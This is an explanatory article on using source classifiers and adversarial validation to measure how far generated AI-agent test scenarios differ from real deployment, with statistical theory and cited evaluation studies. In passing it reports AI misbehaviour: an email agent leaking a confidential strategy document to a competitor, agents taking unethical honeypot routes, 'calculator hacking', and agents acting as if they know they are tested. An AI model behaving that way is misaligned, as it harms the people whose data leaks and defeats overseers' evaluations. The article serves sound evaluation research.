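# Using classifiers to measure how far generated agent tasks differ from real ones

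## Generated, human-written and deployment-derived agent tasks, and how a classifier compares them

A source classifier is a model that predicts which of two or more collections an item came from. Suppose it learns from some of a few hundred tasks that a language model wrote and a few hundred that people wrote. Its score on the remaining tasks, called separability, shows how easily the two collections can be told apart. The technique has been familiar in data-science competitions for about a decade, and it is also useful in AI safety. Developers often test AI agents (language models that can operate tools such as a mailbox or a database) on tasks that other language models wrote, and they need to know whether good behaviour on those tasks will carry over to real work.

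A high score doesn't show whether the difference matters. The classifier may have detected a difference that changes how an agent behaves, or only a habit of punctuation. Generation artefacts are traces of the writing process that have no bearing on the behaviour under test, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart from differences that matter.

### Scenarios and transcripts

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) includes a run in which an employee asks an email agent to send a confidential strategy document to someone at another company. At the third step, the agent calls its email tool to send the file to the chief technology officer of a potential competitor, with a request to treat it as confidential. The file contains financial projections and market plans, and nobody has formally approved the disclosure.

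The agent scenario is what the tester sets up before the run: the user's instruction, the mailbox and its files, the tools, and usually a rule for what counts as a failure. Each scenario in *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks, is a record with seven components, including the task description, the smallest set of data fields the task legitimately needs, the tool specifications and the expected leaks.

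The transcript records every message, tool call and tool result that followed. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the instructions and responses, the tool calls with their inputs, and the final output. One scenario can yield many transcripts, since another agent might stop at step two and ask for approval. A transcript also contains the agent's writing, so a classifier that compares transcripts may detect differences between agents rather than between scenarios.

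### Where scenarios come from

A generated scenario is written wholly or mostly by a language model. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,072 scenarios, most of them generated. Human experts wrote seven complete examples for each of sixteen types of risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 expanded each set of seven into 100 candidates, and filtering kept 60, so the model wrote about nine in ten of the final scenarios. GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, played the user who pressures the agent, and was the main judge of whether the agent behaved safely.

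In their published example, an agent must review a building permit whose summary wrongly states that all inspections passed. Over three turns, the user presses the agent to finalise the permit anyway. The user always writes in complete, tidy sentences and twice appeals to the "workflow", while real permit clerks may well write differently.

Human-written scenarios are slower to make and not always realistic. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise of the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes that covered 12 office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee or processing a refund. The institutes defined 5 to 15 scoring criteria per task by hand. They left irrelevant files in the environment, as a real workplace would, and connected the agent to one real service, a Slack workspace. However, a language model played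 the user, and reviewers still found agents behaving as though they knew they were in a simulation.

Deployment-derived scenarios start from records of use. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Li et al., 2026) derives 281 tasks from 76,155 tool-using sessions in OpenClaw, an agent system for software developers, or about one task for every 270 sessions. The other sessions were duplicates, were low in quality, could not be scored automatically, or failed review. The pipeline also rewrites each request into a standalone instruction, removes private identifiers and rebuilds the user's files. The term "naturalistic scenario" covers tasks like these as well as tasks that people wrote for their own purposes.

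Those numbers partly explain why developers generate scenarios in bulk. Privacy is another reason. Wang and colleagues point out that production records often contain sensitive data or are too sparse for thorough testing, especially before a product has launched. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see real conversations. Developers can also generate rare situations, such as attempts to leak a strategy document to a competitor, of which ordinary logs might contain very few.

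### The shared-generator problem

When one generator supplies both the training and test scenarios, its recurring patterns can inflate an agent's test score. Suppose a model writes ten thousand scenarios about confidential files, and a developer trains an agent on nine thousand and tests it on the rest. If the scenarios tend to mention a deadline just before the dangerous step, the agent can learn to be careful around deadlines. It will then score well on the last thousand partly because they contain the same pattern.

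*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, is the most instructive published case so far, though not a pure one. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the paper's honeypot tests, which tempt an agent with an unethical way of reaching its goal. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted cut misbehaviour on the tests only from 22 to 15 percent. Better-written responses that explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent, and more data lowered it to about 1 percent. However, the paper reports that training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma matched the gain on the honeypots with 1/28 of the data and did better on an older version of the audit.

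So a good test score can come from similarity between the training and test data. The experiment doesn't show how much of that similarity was due to the generator's style, because the training scenarios also shared the tests' plot. Separating style from plot would require scenarios with the same plots by different writers.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, tested whether a safety judge trained on generated transcripts had merely learned the quirks of the engine that produced them. A safety judge is a model that reads finished transcripts and labels them safe or unsafe. The engine generated 1,000 transcripts for a benchmark and 2,000 more for training the judge. After training, the judge's accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0 to 87.6 percent, which is decent evidence that it learned something transferable. On the engine's own benchmark, its accuracy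 at naming the source of a risk rose from 6.6 to 32.2 percent. That is a different and harder task, so comparing the two gains can't show how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the engine. Results for judges are also limited evidence about agents, which have to act.

Generators also appear to leave traces in their tasks that are strong enough to change scores. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks written by a model favour that model, partly through its style, even when the prompts ask for diversity. This evidence comes mainly from machine translation. When the model also did the grading, the effect was large enough that each model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) reports the same tendency on two other tasks. Both studies tested models on benchmarks they had generated themselves. An agent trained on a generator's output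 would presumably have a similar but smaller advantage on that generator's tasks, but neither study tested this.

The usual precautions don't solve this problem. *SafeMCP* (2026) checked the separation of training and test data by counting shared runs of 7 and 13 words. This catches copying, but two scenarios can follow the same template without sharing a 13-word run. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents on one evaluator's scores and tested them with a different evaluator. This guards against the evaluator's quirks but not the scenario writer's.

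### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the data came from and the population the agent encounters later. It helps to distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in what follows from them.

Under covariate shift, the inputs or their proportions change, while the outcome for each input stays the same. In an invented example, an agent leaks 2 percent of sensitive files that carry a "confidential" header and 30 percent of those that don't. If nine in ten test files have the header, the measured leak rate is 4.8 percent. In an office where one in ten has it, the same agent leaks 27.2 percent. Style can shift as well. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users.

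Conditional shift means that the outcome changes for the same observed input. Suppose the test's email tool always reports success, while the office's tool sometimes returns a request for approval, which makes the agent stop. The leak rate then differs even though the instruction, file and recipient are identical. A source classifier given only the scenario's text can't detect this difference. If it is given transcripts, it can detect the approval requests, because they are now part of the input. The kind of shift therefore depends on how much of the record counts as input.

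Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured something close to this split, though not in these terms, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. They then separated the error due to changed conversations from the error due to a changed environment, such as tools that did not behave as they do in production. The environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect copy of it, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A classifier comparing only the conversation openings would therefore have missed the main cause of the largest errors.

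### The basic procedure

The comparison itself takes very little machinery:

1. Put both pools into the same format, and label every item by its pool, say 1 for generated and 0 for human-written.
2. Shuffle them and set part of the data aside.
3. Train a classifier on the remainder to predict the label.
4. Score the items set aside, and read off the accuracy or the AUC.

Testing on held-out items is essential because a flexible classifier can memorise its training items and appear to separate two identical pools. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. AUC is the chance that a random item from one pool gets a higher score than a random item from the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect separation. Accuracy is misleading when the pools differ in size. For example, if the 1,072 scenarios of Jia and colleagues are compared with the 12 of Baek and colleagues, a classifier that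 labels every scenario "generated" has an accuracy of 98.9 percent but an AUC of 0.5.

The number of held-out items determines how far above 0.5 a score must be to indicate a difference. Husain (2024), in *Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, suggests 0.60 as an example of a score that shows a difference. He also warns that a score near chance is weak evidence of similarity, since another model or other features might have revealed a difference.

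### Adversarial validation, from Kaggle to Uber

The method got the name in Husain's title from data-science contests. Contestants get labelled training data and an unlabelled test set, and they hold back some of the training data to estimate their final score. The estimate is poor if the test set differs from the training set. Zając (2016), in *Adversarial Validation, Explained*, proposed training a classifier to tell training items from test items, then estimating the score on the training items that look most like test items.

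FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one* tried three classifiers on data from a bank's customer-satisfaction contest, and all of them separated training data from test data at within a fifth of a percentage point of chance. Validation scores carried over to the final leaderboard, where a random forest with a validation AUC of 75.3 percent got 74.4. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part two* turns to financial data, where the classifier reached 0.87 even though the two sets had looked hard to separate in a plot. Ordinary validation had slightly favoured a more elaborate model that then did worse on the leaderboard, while validating on the 5,000 most test-like training items ranked the two models correctly. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Validation Overview* (2020) reports that the term was by then appearing in winning solutions on Kaggle, the main contest site.

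Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, applied adversarial validation in industry and knew of no earlier published study. They trace the name to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the originals. At Uber, they were predicting which riders would respond to marketing, using snapshots of behaviour at different dates. A classifier told an earlier snapshot from a later one perfectly, with an AUC of 100 percent. Removing the features that revealed the date, which left 281 of 309, raised the marketing model's average test AUC by 3.9 percent.

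In Pan and colleagues' results on seven public datasets, near-perfect separability was a poor guide to how much dropping features would help. Six of the datasets had a training-against-test AUC of 98 to 100 percent, and on those the best method of dropping features improved the outcome model by anywhere from 1.2 to 5.5 percent. On one dataset, a different method of choosing the features to drop cut the model's test AUC from 64.1 to 52.4 percent, close to guessing, apparently because the features that separated the sets also predicted the outcome. Pan and colleagues call what they detect "concept drift", though their classifier used only inputs and many writers keep that term for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs.

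Husain applies the same routine to language-model data, for instance to compare fine-tuning data with production data. In his demonstration, the words that distinguished the two pools were formatting markers such as "END-UI-FORMAT". These markers look harmless, but they were traces of an accidental change to a prompt template that had caused the model's odd behaviour.

### Neighbouring uses of the same tool

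In a machine learning contest, the goal is to do well on the test set, so it is a good result if a classifier trained to tell training data from test data gets an AUC of only 0.5. For agents, the test set is only a stand-in for deployment. If the same generator wrote both the training and test tasks, this check, called adversarial validation, may well return 0.5 even if both sets differ from deployment, so a good test score deserves suspicion. In that case, it is more informative to compare the generated scenarios with naturalistic ones.

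A provenance classifier is trained on labels that name an origin, such as a person, GPT-5.4 or Claude, and predicts which of those candidates wrote an item. Adversarial validation tests only whether two particular sets differ, for whatever reason. For example, the Singapore and Korean institutes implemented their shared tasks in separate environments, so a classifier could perhaps tell the two versions apart from file paths alone, even though people wrote both.

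Detecting AI-written text in general is harder than comparing two pools of scenarios. A general detector, such as one a teacher might use on a suspicious essay, has to decide whether any language model wrote a passage, even if the model or subject was absent from its training data. A classifier that compares two pools only has to work on those pools, whose labels are already known. A general detector could also correctly flag every item in two generated pools without showing whether only one of them is full of deadlines.

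## What theory says a classifier's accuracy measures

When the two pools are the same size, a source classifier's accuracy sets a minimum on how different the two populations are. It doesn't set a maximum, which is needed to guarantee that test results will carry over to deployment.

### Accuracy and total variation distance

Let P be the population of scenarios that a generator would write under some prompt, and Q the population that people would write. An event is any yes-or-no property of a scenario, such as "mentions a deadline" or "runs past 200 words without a spelling mistake". The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. If 65 percent of generated scenarios mention a deadline and 35 percent of human-written ones do, TV is at least 0.30. It is higher if some other property, or combination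 of properties, differs more.

A classifier that outputs labels picks out an event of its own: the set A of scenarios that it labels "generated". In balanced pools, half of the items come from P, and the classifier is right about those that fall in A. The other half come from Q, and it is right about those that fall outside A. Its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = 1/2 × P(A) + 1/2 × (1 − Q(A)) = 1/2 + 1/2 × (P(A) − Q(A)).

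Only the difference P(A) − Q(A) depends on the classifier. The best possible classifier maximizes this difference, and the maximum is TV, so the best possible accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. A classifier achieves this by labeling a scenario "generated" whenever it is more probable under P than under Q.

Nobody knows those probabilities for real scenarios, so a trained classifier usually detects an event with a smaller difference in probability than the best one. If the classifier's true accuracy is a, that difference is 2a − 1, and TV must be at least that large. In the example above, a classifier that only checks for deadlines would be right 65 percent of the time, so TV must be at least 0.30.

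*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves both results and applies them to road tests of self-driving cars, to check whether two sets of drives are similar enough for a fair comparison of software versions. With the software held fixed, a classifier told one week's drives from another's with 53.3 percent accuracy, so TV was at least about 0.07. For drives in different regions, the accuracy was 66.5 percent, so TV was at least 0.33.

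When the pools differ in size, the accuracy in the formula has to be the average of the share of generated items labelled correctly and the share of human-written items labelled correctly.

Discarding information from the records can lower the TV between two pools but never raise it. Lu and colleagues classified compressed numerical summaries of each drive, not the raw logs, so any lower bound on TV for the summaries also holds for the full logs. Similarly, the TV between two pools of complete transcripts is at least as large as the TV between their opening instructions alone.

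A detector can identify the source of several items more reliably than the source of one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) considers a social media account whose posts all come either from a person or from a language model. If the TV for single posts is 0.1, even the best possible detector does only slightly better than chance on one post. But for a batch of independent posts, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. The paper estimates that halving the TV for single posts roughly quadruples the number needed for reliable detection. So a tester can be sure that two large pools of scenarios differ even if nobody could reliably sort the scenarios one at a time.

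### The ROC curve, and why AUC is a different quantity

Most classifiers output a score, and the user picks the threshold above which an item counts as "generated". For every threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of generated items labelled correctly (vertical axis) against the share of human-written items wrongly labelled "generated" (horizontal axis). Random guessing produces the diagonal, where the two shares are equal.

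At any threshold, the vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal is P(A) − Q(A), the same difference as before, so it can't exceed TV. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio, the probability of an item under P divided by its probability under Q, reaches this limit. It does so at the threshold where the two probabilities are equal. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) adds that no other score's ROC curve rises above the likelihood ratio's at any point.

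AUC is the area under the whole ROC curve, while the gap comes from a single point on it. *On the equivalence between Kolmogorov-Smirnov and ROC curve metrics for binary classification* (Adeodato and Melo, 2016) gives an example in which a classifier ranks nine items, with the three from one class in first, fourth and sixth place and the six from the other class in the remaining places. The largest gap is 0.5, because a threshold just after the sixth item has all of the first class and half of the second above it. The AUC of the same ranking is 0.72, because 13 of the 18 cross-class pairs are in the right order.

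Nor does one number determine the other. Here are two invented pairs of pools, both with a TV of 0.30:

- In the first pair, 65 percent of generated scenarios and 35 percent of human-written ones mention a deadline, and nothing else differs. The best possible AUC is 0.65.
- In the second pair, 30 percent of generated scenarios contain a phrase that people never use, 30 percent of human-written ones contain a typo that the generator never makes, and the remaining 70 percent of each pool are alike. The best possible AUC is 0.755.

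For a given total variation distance (TV), the best possible AUC is between 1/2 + TV/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. The upper limit, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from earlier work on text detectors, is the useful one because it can be rearranged to give a minimum TV. A true AUC of A implies a TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The AUC of 0.87 that FastML found on financial data therefore corresponds to a TV of at least 0.49, and Husain's example threshold of 0.60 corresponds to at least 0.11. Putting those AUCs into the accuracy formula would give TVs of 0.74 and 0.20, which the data may not support.

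### The classifier two-sample test

All of this concerns true accuracy, but a tester only has an estimate from a limited number of held-out items. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) presents a test of whether an accuracy above one half could be luck. As in the basic procedure, the tester labels the items from two pools, here of equal size, shuffles and splits them, trains a classifier, and computes its accuracy on the held-out items. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two identical populations would produce an accuracy at least that high. If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, such as 0.05, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the populations are the same.

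The null distribution is the distribution of the accuracy when P and Q are the same. In that case, an item's label is unrelated to its content, so each prediction is right with probability 1/2, and the number of correct predictions among n test items follows a Binomial(n, 1/2) distribution. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). These results hold for both logistic regression and large neural networks, because no test items are used in training. They do assume that the test items are independent, so they would not apply to sixty variations on seven examples.

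A classifier's accuracy on n held-out items is z = 2√n × (accuracy − 1/2) standard deviations above chance. An accuracy of 0.56 on 400 items gives z = 2 × 20 × 0.06 = 2.4, and an accuracy of 0.512 on 10,000 items gives the same value, z = 2 × 100 × 0.012 = 2.4.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | 400 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy | 0.56 | 0.512 |
| z | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One-sided p-value | about 0.009 | about 0.008 |
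| Estimated TV floor | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| Floor at 95 percent confidence | about 0.04 | about 0.008 |

The p-values are nearly the same, but the first floor is five times as high as the second. A p-value measures how hard it is to explain a result by chance, and with a large enough sample, even a trivial difference is hard to explain that way. The last row replaces the measured accuracy with the lower end of its confidence interval, as Lu and colleagues do, to allow for sampling error. This lowers both floors by about two thirds, so 400 items are not enough to support the claim that "TV is at least 0.12".

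Lu and colleagues had the same problem with artificial data. They built one pair of datasets that differed only in a small region and another pair that differed broadly. The classifier's accuracy was 0.531 on the first pair and 0.649 on the second, but the p-value was 0.012 for both. This was because of how they calculated the p-values, not because of sample size. They shuffled the labels a limited number of times, and 0.012 was the smallest value this procedure could return.

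A non-significant result can also mislead. Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 0.56 and the significance level is 0.05. The formula gives a power of about 78 percent with 400 held-out items but about 33 percent with 100, so the smaller test would miss the difference two times out of three. If the true accuracy were 0.51, a power of 80 percent would require about 15,500 held-out items, many more than most collections of agent scenarios contain.

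Testers face a trade-off in how they split the data. More training items may produce a better classifier, while more test items make a given accuracy easier to distinguish from chance. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments on papers from a machine learning conference, a neural network distinguished Bayesian methods papers from deep learning papers in every trial, with only 216 test items. When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, it detected a difference in only 0.2 percent of trials. But differences in topic are probably much easier to detect than differences between two sets of email tasks.

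### The proxy A-distance

Researchers in domain adaptation have a related measure. Their field studies predictors that learn from one population, the source domain, and then have to work on another, the target domain. For agent safety, the source might be generated transcripts and the target might be transcripts from deployment. The proxy A-distance is

2 × (1 − 2 × error),

where "error" is the held-out error of a classifier that tries to tell the two domains apart. Since error is 1 − accuracy, this equals 2 × (2a − 1), or twice the TV floor. It runs from 0 for a classifier that guesses to 2 for one that makes no mistakes. The accuracies of 0.56 and 0.512 correspond to distances of 0.24 and 0.048.

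*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) traces the proxy A-distance to *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. The true A-distance is twice the largest difference in probability between two distributions over a chosen collection of events. That largest difference is hard to find, so the proxy uses the error of a trained classifier instead. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* trains either a linear classifier or a deeper neural network for this, and the two can give different distances for the same data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that such a divergence depends on the class of classifiers used. A reported distance of 0.24 between two pools is therefore incomplete without the name of the classifier.

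### The Ben-David bound

The reason domain adaptation researchers care about this distance is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, that limits how badly a predictor can do in a new domain. Take a safety judge that learned from generated transcripts and will now read real ones. Apart from a correction for sampling error, the theorem gives

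target error ≤ source error + 1/2 × divergence + λ.

The source error is the judge's error rate on generated transcripts, which the developer can measure directly.

Suppose the judge belongs to some class of possible judges, such as all the settings of one neural network. Any two judges in the class disagree about some set of transcripts, and that set may be more probable in one domain than in the other. The divergence is twice the largest such difference in probability over all pairs of judges. Half the divergence can't exceed TV, because TV is the largest difference over all possible events, and the disagreement sets are only some of those events.

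The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single judge in the class achieves. If every judge in the class does badly on at least one of the two domains, λ is large, and success on generated transcripts is no reason to expect success on real ones.

The proof compares the trained judge h with the best joint judge h*. On real transcripts, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their rate on generated transcripts by at most half the divergence. On generated transcripts, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up, the error of h on real transcripts is at most its source error, plus half the divergence, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

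If the source error is 5 percent, λ is 3 percent and the half-divergence is 0.12, the judge's error on real transcripts is at most 20 percent. If the half-divergence is 0.80 instead, the limit rises to 88 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error expected from flipping a coin.

### Why a classifier's score doesn't cap the loss

Inserting a trained source classifier's result into the theorem as the divergence does not give a guaranteed worst case, because the theorem requires a number at least as large as the true divergence. The classifier's result is too small or, at best, exactly right. Each event it finds shows that the domains differ by at least a certain amount, but doesn't rule out another event on which they differ more.

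The exact formula from Ben-David and colleagues uses the classifier with the lowest possible error in its class, but they note that finding this classifier is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. In their experiments, they approximate it with ordinary training. The approximation may well give a good idea of which pairs of domains are further apart, but it underestimates the distance, so the actual result could be worse than a worst case calculated from it.

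Even if we could find the best classifier, the theorem would still add a correction for using a finite sample. The correction depends on the number of unlabelled items and on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of judges is. For a VC dimension of 100, which is tiny by current standards, and 1,000 items from each domain, the correction at 95 percent confidence is about 4.9, even though the error rate being bounded can't exceed 1. With a million items from each domain, it is still about 0.2. So for collections of a few hundred scenarios, the bound helps identify what can go wrong but is too loose to give a useful estimate of the error rate.

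A chance-level score, as Husain warned, may mean that the classifier was too weak. For example, suppose the user in each scenario is either formal or casual, and the task either has a deadline or doesn't. In the generated pool, formal users always have deadlines and casual users never do. In the human-written pool, it is the other way round. Each feature occurs in half of the scenarios in both pools. A logistic regression with one weight for tone and one for deadlines would stay at 50 percent accuracy, because neither feature on its own distinguishes the pools. But the pools have no combination in common, so TV is 1, and a classifier that used the two features together would make no mistakes.

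High classifier accuracy doesn't imply that the judge will have a high error rate in deployment. At an accuracy of 0.95, TV is at least 0.90. If the judge's class can express the same distinction, the theorem permits almost any error rate, so it can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. Suppose the generator ends every instruction with a full stop and people never do. A source classifier could then separate the two pools perfectly, but a judge that ignores full stops would do equally well on both.

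Ben-David and colleagues use disagreement sets instead of total variation (TV) because only some differences between domains can affect a given class of predictors. For example, two judges that read only the tool calls can't disagree because of a phrase in the user's message. A source classifier that reads the whole transcript might detect that phrase and reach an accuracy of 0.95, and its floor of 0.90 would then be far above the half-divergence that matters for the judge. A tester could avoid this by giving the source classifier only what the judge sees. If the judge or the agent is a large language model that reads everything, this restriction rules out very few differences.

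Separability also doesn't measure λ. Measuring λ requires correct labels from both domains, and a source classifier uses none. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented medical case. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays flags 0.1 percent of patients in August and 5 percent in January. Since the program is the same, the X-rays must have changed. One possibility is covariate shift, in which a given finding still indicates pneumonia as strongly as before. Another is an epidemic, in which the disease has the same symptoms as ever but a symptom such as a cough has become a much stronger sign of pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues call this label shift, and they state that without some assumption about what stayed the same, nobody can work out the program's new accuracy from unlabelled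 data.

For an agent, unlike a judge, the quantity of interest is usually a failure rate, and a simpler inequality applies. If the agent fails on each kind of scenario as often in deployment as in testing, and only the mix of scenarios changes, then its overall failure rate can change by at most TV multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest of those failure rates. In the earlier example of files with and without a "confidential" header, TV is 0.8 (nine in ten files against one in ten) and the leak rates are 2 and 30 percent, so the limit is 0.8 × 0.28, or 22.4 percentage points, which equals the actual difference between the agent's leak rates in the test and the office.

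The agent reaches the limit because its failures depend on the same feature that separates the pools. If it leaked 5 percent of files with or without the header, its failure rate would be the same in both pools, but a classifier trained only on where the files came from would score just as well. The classifier therefore can't distinguish the two agents. The inequality also needs an upper bound on TV, so it has the same practical weakness as the theorem.

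### Realism win rates as AUCs

Some studies replace the trained classifier with a language model that reads two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) defines the realism win rate as the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript. The rate was 4.6 percent for the paper's standard automated coding audits.

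Suppose that the judge gives each transcript a realism score without regard to the other one, then picks the higher score and tosses a coin in a tie. It makes a mistake whenever the test transcript outscores the real one. AUC is the probability of the reverse, with half the probability of a tie added, as *ScoreShield* (2026) sets out in its analysis of similarity scores. Every pair falls under one or the other, so

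win rate = 1 − AUC.

A win rate of 4.6 percent thus corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95, and parity at 50 percent corresponds to an AUC of 0.5. Comparing two transcripts is easier than judging one, because the judge knows that exactly one of them is real, so the judge would not necessarily label 95 percent of single transcripts correctly. By the conversion given earlier, an AUC of 0.954 implies a TV of at least 0.70, and the same scores with the best threshold would label at least 85 percent of single transcripts correctly.

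AUC also measures the distance between pairs in an exact sense. Suppose someone draws one test transcript and one real transcript, then hands them over in random order. By the same argument as for single items, the best possible accuracy at guessing the order is 1/2 plus half the TV between the two kinds of ordered pair. The best way to guess is to compare likelihood ratios, and the accuracy of doing so is by definition the maximal AUC. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* classes the maximal AUC as a variational divergence between pairs, which is why no formula can convert it into the TV of single items.

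The assumption of independent scores is doubtful for language models. Menon, in *Measuring eval awareness*, found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second, and that one judge's pairwise win rates were 28 to 45 percent even though the scores it gave transcripts separately implied a rate of zero. Those win rates correspond to AUCs of 0.55 to 0.72, while the separate scores correspond to an AUC of 1. The equation is still convenient for putting studies on a common scale, but with a judge like that, the result depends heavily on whether the tester asks for pairwise comparisons or separate scores.

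### From a score to a density ratio

A classifier's scores provide more information than its accuracy because they can indicate how much more common each item is in one population than in the other.

Let s be the probability the classifier gives that an item x came from deployment, and train it on equally many test and deployment items. If s is exactly right, Bayes' rule gives

s = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

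where q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities, or densities, of the item in deployment and in the test set. The probability that it came from the test set is 1 − s = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Dividing the first by the second cancels the shared denominator and leaves

s / (1 − s) = q(x) / p(x).

An item with a score of 0.8 is four times as common in deployment as in testing, and one with a score of 0.2 is a quarter as common. If the classifier was trained on twice as many test items as deployment items, the ratio must be doubled. Importance weighting uses these ratios to adjust test results to better reflect deployment.

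The derivation requires a well-calibrated score, meaning that 80 percent of the items with a score of 0.8 come from deployment. Calibration guarantees that the ratio is right on average across items that share a score, but it is right for each item only if the classifier has used everything that distinguishes the two populations. For example, a classifier that gives every item a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on balanced pools, yet its ratio is always 1, however different the pools are. In the example with tone and deadlines, the logistic regression's ratios would all be 1, whereas the true ratios are zero for half of the combinations and infinite for the other half.

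The ratios are also unreliable when scores are close to 0 or 1, where a small error in the score can greatly change the ratio. Moving a score from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the ratio from 1 to 1.04, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it from 49 to 99, and a score of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999. A slightly overconfident classifier could therefore make one test scenario count as much as several hundred others. The ratios are least reliable for the pools that differ most, because a source classifier that separates the pools almost perfectly gives mostly scores in this range.

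## Designing the comparison for agent tasks and transcripts

A source classifier can only find differences in the part of the record it is given, so the tester first has to choose whether to give it the instruction alone, the instruction with its tools and environment, or the whole transcript.

### The unit of comparison

Instructions are the easiest part of a task to compare. They exist before any agent runs, so they contain none of the agent's writing, and a person can read a few hundred of them in an afternoon. But similar instructions can come with very different environments. A real mailbox might hold 40,000 messages and a generated one twelve, and a classifier given only the instruction "forward the contract to legal" can't detect that difference.

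One part of a generated record can also differ from real data while another part stays close to it. Wang and colleagues tested the measures in *SynAE* by masking words in the instructions of existing benchmarks and having a language model fill the gaps. On a benchmark of tourist recommendations, masking about 90 percent of the words hardly changed the mix of tools in the resulting records (a TV of 0.04), but only 24 percent of the final answers were still close to a real one. On a benchmark that includes file operations and travel booking, masking only about 10 percent of the words changed the mix of tools much more (a TV of 0.45). A separate classifier for each part is therefore more informative than a single classifier for the whole record.

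Using the same tasks in the real and simulated runs isolates the effect of the environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took records of their own institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each record, and the researchers ran those tasks in a simulated environment where another model played the user and the tools. Most models did worse than chance at picking the test transcript from a pair, and the best was right 62 percent of the time.

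Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a similar design with newer models in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, with less encouraging results. They started each simulation from the first user message of one of 50 real transcripts, cut both versions before the second user message, and showed each pair in both orders. For two of the Claude models, the best single technique for improving realism still left the realism win rate below 20 percent. Apparently, the environment can reveal that a scenario is a test even when the task is real. But the environment can be made more realistic. Kissane and colleagues raised the win rate of their coding audits from 4.6 to 32.8 percent by supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

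When whole transcripts are compared, differences between the models that acted as the agent can affect the result. In the comparison by Souly and colleagues, all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the test transcripts came from the same model that judged them. If models find their own habits natural, this difference might partly explain why several judges did worse than chance.

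Such habits are easy to detect. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, attributed unseen coding transcripts to the right agent 85.7 percent of the time, against 11.1 percent for guessing, using patterns of actions such as creating a file and then running a test. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, described each of 111 agents with eight numbers, including the share of its actions that were file reads and how often it finished without checking its work. They left out success rates, token counts and tool names. Matching profiles from one half of the code repositories to profiles from the other half identified the right agent 85.1 percent of the time, against 0.9 percent for guessing, though the agents had not all attempted the same mix of tasks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*,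 were 91 to 99 percent accurate in identifying which of 24 models was running, but they used tasks designed to provoke revealing choices.

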